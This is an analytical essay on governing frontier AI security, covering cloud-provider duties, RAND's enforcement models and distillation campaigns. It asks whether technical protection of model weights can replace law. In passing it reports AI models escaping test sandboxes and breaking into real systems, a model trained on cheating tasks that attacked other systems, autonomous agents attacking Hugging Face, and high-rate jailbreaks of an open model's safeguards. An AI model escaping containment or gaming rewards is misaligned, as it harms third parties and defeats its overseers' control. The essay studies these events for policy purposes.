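Many AI companies rent their accelerators, so a government can also act through the firms that own the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud providers four legal roles. They would secure the infrastructure, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify what customers told the government, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board.

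Providers could start with the billing and performance data they already have. To confirm that a customer ran a required safety test, they would also need to see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else.

Several leading AI companies run their own data centres or have close ties to firms that do. A provider has little reason to report its own research division or its most important customer. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, but a government would still need its own way to check those records.

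The United States began to build such a system under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the customer checks became a final rule.

### RAND's four ways to enforce security

A legislature that wants companies to secure their weights has to decide who sets the standard and what happens to a company that ignores it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), sets out four models.

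| Model | Who has to comply | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
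| Self-regulation with government support | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first model, Congress would create a new institute in the Commerce Department. The institute's staff would review each company's security plan, inspect its sites and try to break into its systems. They could also suspend a company's operations. RAND expects only this model, of the four, to defend against foreign states. The FRONTIER Act resembles this model but relies more on private auditors.

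The second approach uses the government's buying power. A company would have to meet security standards before federal agencies could use its models, and it would lose that business if it stopped meeting them. But if the standards were too strict, companies could decline to sell to the government.

Under industry certification, developers would write the standards and expel members who broke them. The standards would probably fit working conditions better, but members would have an interest in keeping them lenient. Under self-regulation, the government would only help, for instance by sharing intelligence about attackers or giving companies access to its vetting programmes. The SL5 draft's request for help with staff vetting would fit this model, though a government could grant it under any of the four.

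The ratings in the table are judgements. Mitch and colleagues studied existing security regimes and interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. They found too little public data to determine which regime produced the best security, but the older regimes provide more evidence of how compliance fails.

The American power industry tried voluntary standards for years under an industry body called NERC, but some companies did not follow them fully. After the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history, Congress made such standards mandatory and gave NERC the power to penalise violators.

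The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample of them in 2019, some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract. In health care, the government also found widespread violations once it began to audit organisations that had been assessing themselves. These cases are the best evidence in the study against relying on companies' self-assessments. They also count against the SL5 draft's plan to let companies certify their own buildings.

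Outside assessors can fail too. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools that check merchants' networks missed known weaknesses, and merchants received certificates anyway.

### Reactors and power grids

Network segmentation has been regulated at American nuclear plants since 2009, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required them to defend their computers against cyberattacks. The need for such defenses was clear by 2003, when a computer worm entered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down at the time.

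The Commission's guidance describes layers of networks, with the safety systems innermost. Plants commonly separate the important layers with data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Engineers outside can read the reactor's measurements, but nobody can send a command back through the same link.

Plants took until about the end of 2017 to carry out their full security programmes, which government inspectors then checked site by site. In 2019, the Commission's inspector general concluded that the inspections generally gave reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but warned that the agency might struggle to keep enough inspectors with the right skills.

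Some evidence suggests that the separation works. American prosecutors revealed in 2022 that Russian intelligence officers had broken into the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in 2017. The computers they reached had no direct connection to the equipment that controls the plant. This case alone doesn't show that the rule made the difference, because the plant might have separated its networks anyway.

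AI companies can't simply copy the diode used in nuclear plants. In a plant, the diode blocks incoming commands and lets measurements out freely, whereas a company guarding model weights mostly needs to stop data from getting out. A diode that only let data in would protect the weights, but it would also block the model's output, which is the company's product.

The power grid is a closer comparison, because its control centres have to exchange data in both directions. NERC's standards require utilities to draw an electronic boundary around important systems, send outside traffic through identified access points and block any connection they can't justify. Compliance has been imperfect, and in 2019 NERC fined one power company $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards. The public knows about these violations only because a law created the duty to comply, the audits and the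 penalty.

The grid rules also had a gap that AI regulators could easily repeat. They focused on the network boundary and required little monitoring of traffic inside it, so an intruder who got through might go unnoticed. In January 2023 federal regulators ordered a new standard to fix this, and they approved it in June 2025. The first utilities have until 2028 to comply.

### Slow drafting, checklists and too few inspectors

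If Congress had copied the SL5 draft into a statute in March, it would have had to either leave the draft's open questions as loopholes or fix guesses in law. Agencies can update rules faster than Congress, but they don't always do so. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the rules for high-risk chemical plants that found the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023, so the agency could no longer enforce it.

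Drafting laws in a hurry leads to mistakes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced repeatedly refers to lettered subsections of its definitions, which have only numbered ones. A committee can correct that quickly, but mistakes about how a data centre works are harder to spot.

Precise rules can also turn security into a checklist. Suppose a law capped the data leaving a 1 TB model's enclave at 0.1 MB per second, the rate at which a hidden theft took two years in the earlier example. An inspector could check the setting in minutes. If thieves then learned to compress weights 32-fold instead of 16-fold, the theft would take only one year under the same cap, and every company would still pass its inspection.

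The law could instead require that any theft through the network take at least two years. That rule would still work if compression improved, but the inspector would have to judge how far a thief could compress the weights and how much data they could send unnoticed. Experts disagree about both. Mitch and colleagues found the same trade-off in other industries, with no single best answer. For AI, a sensible compromise might be to set the required outcome in the statute and let an agency revise the numbers every year.

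That agency would need people who understand the technology. The office that enforces American health privacy rules at one point had only 60 investigators to cover more than a million organisations. AI regulators would have far fewer organisations to oversee, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, but they would struggle to hire engineers whom those companies also want to employ.

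The FRONTIER Act tries to get around this by licensing private verifiers. Each developer would choose, and presumably pay, its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and allows a verifier's licence to be revoked. But it also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, so an injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct. The government would still need enough expertise to notice when a verifier had done a poor job. Congress could also use its own auditors. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the Government Accountability Office audit the measures protecting model weights.

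Finally, a country's laws are much harder to enforce abroad. The EU can regulate American companies because they want to sell to Europeans, and the US can regulate companies on its own soil. But both have little power over a developer that moves its training to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues consider this risk serious enough that their scheme for cloud providers depends on many countries adopting it. The same limit applies to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. An order would legally cover a model distilled from a suspended one, but a fine of $10 million a day would be very hard to collect from a company in China with no American business.

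## The argument that technical protection can replace law

Imagine that every company with a powerful model kept it on an isolated network, behind an egress limit and on hardened machines. A government might reasonably ask why it also needed licences, inspectors and fines for AI developers. (Ordinary laws against fraud and hacking would stay in any case.) The argument for doing without such rules has four premises:

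1. Serious harm requires the guarded weights or guarded computing power.
2. Protection can become strong enough in time.
3. Developers will install it unasked.
4. Outsiders can tell that it is in place.

The conclusion holds only if all four conditions are met, because meeting one doesn't make up for failing another. For example, perfect security around one model doesn't stop people from causing the same harm with a different model.

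### Premise 1: harm without a break-in

Customers can do harm without accessing a model's weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude in cyber operations over about six months.

A defender of the premise can reply that Anthropic found and disrupted these operations because it could see how people were using the model, which depends on keeping the weights private. This is a good reply, but it extends "technical protection" from the data centre to the service, where protection is less reliable because filtering depends on inferring the customer's intent. In July, commercial filters wrongly blocked Hugging Face's own investigation.

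Distillation is a harder case because the customer copies some of the model's abilities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six firms of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The firms shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. Ten billion tokens come to only about 40 GB of text, less than an hour's output for the 1 TB-a-day service in the earlier example, so an egress limit that lets ordinary customers receive their answers can't stop distillation.

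Banning accounts has limits too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six firms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the firm redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

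The best reply is that the defences have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A cut of that size would have left between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's whole campaign used a little over 150,000, so even a 99% cut would leave enough exchanges for a campaign of that size, and the distillers will also adapt.

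Making the answers less useful seems harder than reducing their number. The three agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of such defences on three benchmarks, with a 14-billion-parameter teacher model and a 7-billion-parameter student. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended performance. The exception was withholding the teacher's written reasoning, which cut the student's result on a mathematics test to 46% of the undefended level. Altering the text made no consistent difference at any strength. The two models came from the same family and the attacker was naive, so these results may not carry over to frontier models. The mathematics result suggests why distillers try to get Claude to write out its reasoning.

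#### Leaked ideas

A rival with enough chips may need to steal only the research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain per year. A rival whose methods are a year out of date could therefore cut its computing needs to about a third by stealing the missing ideas.

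The study lists 44 ways to obtain such ideas. The experts who took part rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't consider the problem hopeless. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person and system holds only part of the knowledge. The first two of their five levels cost little, and leading companies may already have reached them. The top two would restrict researchers' travel and communication and might need government help.

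A defender of the premise could also reply that stolen ideas are worthless without computing power. This is true, but that computing power belongs to the rival, and no measure in the victim's data centre can restrict it. Export controls or chips with built-in restrictions might, but both need the backing of a state.

#### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the clearest counterexample, if they are good enough to do serious harm. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how far they trail closed models, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by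 a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

Most other estimates of how far open-weight models lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own, including Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports broader tests run by its American counterpart, CAISI. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

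| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | One model released in June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 months on hacking |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
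| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. As Raschka notes, AI companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The best guarded models therefore probably lead by more than three months, but that lead is still short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre or pass a law.

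These models can already do some harm. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. With no provider's safeguards blocking it, the model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built a web page that read a file from any visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

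The experiment cost more than those figures, because preparation added over $100,000. The researchers spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. A criminal starting from nothing would need money and some skill, but not a stolen model.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the same model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Once the weights are public, nobody can add better safeguards to copies already in circulation.

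The best reply is to narrow the premise: only the newest kinds of serious harm require guarded weights, and only for a few months. The newest abilities appear first in guarded models, so guarding those models gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic trusted with Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI similarly describes this lag as preparation time for defenders.

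That version is defensible but much weaker than the argument needs. A delay is useful only if software makers, hospitals and banks use the time, and securing an AI company's data centre can't make them do so. Distillation also shortens the delay. The three agencies say that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, trained an earlier Kimi model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot then published weights, so anyone can download a model with some of the guarded model's capabilities.

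### Premise 2: strong enough, soon enough

The SL5 Task Force wants leading companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the contributors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive sooner, in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows progress. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If they are right, the strongest protection will arrive a year or two after the dangerous models it was meant for.

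The forecasts could easily be wrong. The same group previously predicted much later dates, and even the member who expected such an AI researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The group's main new evidence is an estimate of how much AI has sped up research at one company. But a government deciding whether to rely on the 2028 target can't dismiss the forecasts because they are uncertain, since a one-in-three chance that the target is too late would be enough reason to want another safeguard in place.

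A better reply is that protection can be built in stages. Nevo proposes small pilot facilities that can run a finished model but not train one. If a company discovered after training that its model was dangerous, it could move the model there while the full-scale facilities were being built. The full-scale version would cost tens of billions of dollars, belong to the government and operate much like the national laboratories. Starting with pilots would help with the timetable, but a serious plan for SL5 that relies on government-owned facilities is far from companies protecting themselves without the state.

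A deliberate slowdown would also help, since the forecast explicitly assumes there is none. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and an agreement among rivals needs some way to check and enforce it. A law could provide that. So one of the most obvious ways to make the second premise true is to use law, which technical protection was supposed to replace.

#### Can anything stop a state?

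Some security specialists believe that no protection can reliably keep a file in daily use away from a leading intelligence service that badly wants it, and that companies would never accept the restrictions a serious attempt at protection requires. Some of RAND's interviewees agreed.

Proponents reply that the defender only has to make theft take a long time and a lot of resources. The time open-weight models take to catch up gives a rough idea of how long. Suppose a company releases a model six months after training it, and an open-weight model matches it three to ten months after that. The stolen weights would give a thief an advantage only for the first nine to sixteen months after training. If the theft takes two years, the thief gets a worse model than one available to download for free. Even a leading state also has to choose among targets, and a theft that occupies its best specialists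 for years leaves fewer of them for other targets.

I find this reply convincing for ordinary commercial models.

The argument that technical protection can replace law is less convincing for a model that can automate research, because a rival might need the model for only a few months to build something better. Delay also does little against sabotage, or against a model that has to escape only once.

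A defence can also weaken suddenly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. But encrypted drives, links between sites and attestation reports all depend on cryptography. A company that used one of the weak methods would have to replace it, and a spy who had recorded the company's traffic might eventually be able to read it. This was close to the best outcome for such a discovery, because the defenders found the problem first and a replacement already existed.

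### Premise 3: a measure that costs 100 and saves 60

AI companies harden their systems without government orders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in April, months before the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

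The same push did not cover an outside firm's test environment, where things went wrong in the incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July. Someone had left an internet connection open there by mistake, and Anthropic had mostly relied on the environment's settings as its only layer of defence. A company can be willing to spend heavily on security and still overlook a risk at another firm.

Firms may also be unwilling to install technical protection. In an invented example, a security measure costs a firm 100, saves it 60 in expected losses, and saves other people 300. Society gains 260 overall, but the firm loses 40, so it won't install the measure if it cares only about profit. Shifting just over 40 of the benefit from other people to the firm would change its decision, and there are several ways to do that without ordering the firm to act.

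| What changes | Effect on the firm | Firm's result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays 100, saves 60 | −40 | |
| Customers pay more for a protected service | 50 in extra income | +10 | Customers can tell that the protection is real |
| An insurer charges protected firms less | 50 off the premium | +10 | The firm would otherwise have to pay for some of the harm to others |
| The government buys only from protected firms | 70 in extra profit | +30 | The firm wants the government's business |
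| All rivals adopt the same standard | 50 less in lost business | +10 | Nobody quietly drops out |

Insurance works here only if courts or legislators have made the firm liable for part of the damage. If nobody can sue the firm for the 300, its insurer would cover only the firm's own losses, which the 60 already includes, so the harm to others would give the insurer no reason to offer a discount.

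Suppose half of the measure's original cost of 100 is business lost to less careful rivals. If every firm adopts the measure under a shared standard, that loss disappears and each firm pays 50 to save 60. But a firm that secretly dropped out could take 50 in business from its slower rivals, more than the 10 it gains by staying in, so the standard needs someone to catch and punish firms that drop out.

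The incentives don't prove that a security law is necessary. Customer demand alone might be enough, since a bank or a defence contractor may well pay extra for a model that nobody has tampered with. The other three routes depend on liability law, public money or some kind of enforcement, so they still involve the state, though less heavily than a security law would. A direct legal duty would also work if the expected penalty for ignoring it exceeded 40.

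Customers, insurers and governments also have to persuade every developer whose model could do serious harm, because precautions at most firms don't protect anyone from the one that wasn't persuaded. Protecting weights from theft also doesn't help if the developer publishes them.

### Premise 4: what an outsider can check

Suppose a company announces that its best model is on a network with no outside connection. A customer, a rival or a foreign government could look for evidence in three places.

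The company's own statement is the easiest evidence to get. It can cover everything, including plans and mistakes, and Anthropic's August post was fairly frank about its mistakes. A company that lies also risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. However, a company can only report what it knows. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its July incidents after OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of its evaluation records after the fact, so it could have described its containment in good faith and been wrong.

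An auditor can walk through the building, follow the cables and interview the staff, but sees the network only as it is on the day of the visit, and usually only the parts that the company has agreed to show. OpenAI, for example, gave its outside analysts only seven days of the July incident to assess. A company can also refuse access unless a customer, a contract or a law gives it a reason to agree. Companies have even less reason to volunteer for unannounced visits.

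Attestation can run continuously and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, as long as nobody has extracted the chip's keys. But it covers only the software that a chip has loaded. It can't rule out that someone has plugged in a cable elsewhere in the building, that the company keeps a second copy of the weights elsewhere, or that the two people who approved a transfer were working together.

The best case for the premise combines attestation of the software between auditors' visits, audits of the buildings and people, and the company's statement of what both should find. This could work well for a large customer who can insist on it. It would be much less useful to the public, which bears most of the harm in the illustration and has no contract to negotiate.

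### Could law do it alone?

The opposite argument is that a strict enough law makes technical protection unimportant, because the state can forbid theft, dangerous training and careless containment and punish anyone who disobeys. This works only if the law reaches everyone who could cause serious harm and the threat of punishment changes what they do.

The law is mostly unenforceable against foreign thieves. The distillation campaigns went on for well over a year although they broke the American companies' terms of use and regional restrictions. The American agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies, including the FBI, gave AI companies mostly technical advice: detecting suspicious accounts, altering the models' answers and sharing intelligence about attackers.

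The best reply is that law can act on the people and goods a thief depends on. A government can prosecute resellers on its own territory, require cloud providers to identify their customers, and restrict chip exports. Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training, since a firm needs advanced chips to do either at scale. These measures make the thief's work harder, as an egress limit does, but they don't stop him from copying an unprotected file.

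Legal penalties cannot deter a hostile model, but training can change how it behaves. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models, which had gone through stricter training, did not behave nearly as badly.

The law can still regulate the company. It can require tested sandboxes, ban certain training methods and hold the directors liable if a model escapes. Such threats might well have made someone check the open internet connection in July. But the sandbox would still be what holds the model, so containment doesn't depend on the law alone.

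Law has one clear advantage when the harm doesn't involve guarded weights. The first premise of the technical argument fails in that case, but a law against the harm itself still applies to anyone the police can find. For example, breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whichever model the attacker used, including one he downloaded legally.

### Defence, resilience and binding limits

Much of the wider debate is about where to put protection, and its participants combine legal and technical tools more than their slogans suggest.

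Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants society to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. He accepts that AI could be far more dangerous than earlier inventions, but he also fears that power would become concentrated if a government or a few companies took control of AI to keep everyone safe. He argues that people can stay safe without a powerful protector where defence is easier than attack.

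This approach avoids the weakness in premise 1, because it protects the likely victims whatever model the attacker has. The Firefox experiment offers some support, since the successful attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the browser's developers fixed for everyone after the researchers reported it. But a defender has to close every route an attacker could use and get the repairs onto hundreds of millions of computers, while an attacker needs only one route that works. Defensive technology also has the incentive problem from the illustration, since much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

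In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin supports legal liability for harm from AI as well as technical protection. If liability proved too weak, he would consider building a trusted component into industrial AI chips, which would then need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could use it to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't switch off the chips in just one country. Manufacturers seem very unlikely to install this component without a legal order.

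In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They doubt that governments can restrict powerful models to a few organisations for long, because the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and the cost of any given ability keeps falling. Trying to do so could also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose failures would then affect all of society.

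Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability of a society to limit harm and recover from it. In their view, protection belongs mostly at the target of an attack. A request to write a persuasive email may not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's mail system can check the sender, the links and the other recipients. These checks still work if the email came from an open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a role for both technical and legal tools. They recommend technical controls such as fail-safes and strict limits on what an AI system may access, and policies that bring failures to light, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

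The disagreement depends mainly on how quickly AI spreads. If it takes decades, banks and hospitals have time to learn from small failures before a large one, but they may have only a year or two if the AI Futures Project is right. The July break-in at Hugging Face is consistent with both views. Agents attacked the company with no human directing them, which looks like the start of something new, but familiar security mistakes let them out, and ordinary repairs would have made the attack harder.

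People who want binding limits think that resilience comes too late for the worst cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make an AI safe if it is far more capable than humans, so whoever builds one endangers everyone. On their account, even perfect SL5 protection would only determine who has the dangerous AI, so they want an international treaty to stop such work.

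Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends heavily on hardware. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best accelerators of 2024 without international monitoring, and inspectors would need technical means to find and monitor larger collections. A limit on chips weakens as methods improve. At the threefold annual gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, eight chips could after two years do work that would have taken about 70 at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to outlaw publishing research into more efficient methods, which would be far harder to police than a data center.

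Anthropic, an AI company, supports a milder version of this view and wants companies to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. It says it can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race among companies requires coordination between industry and government.
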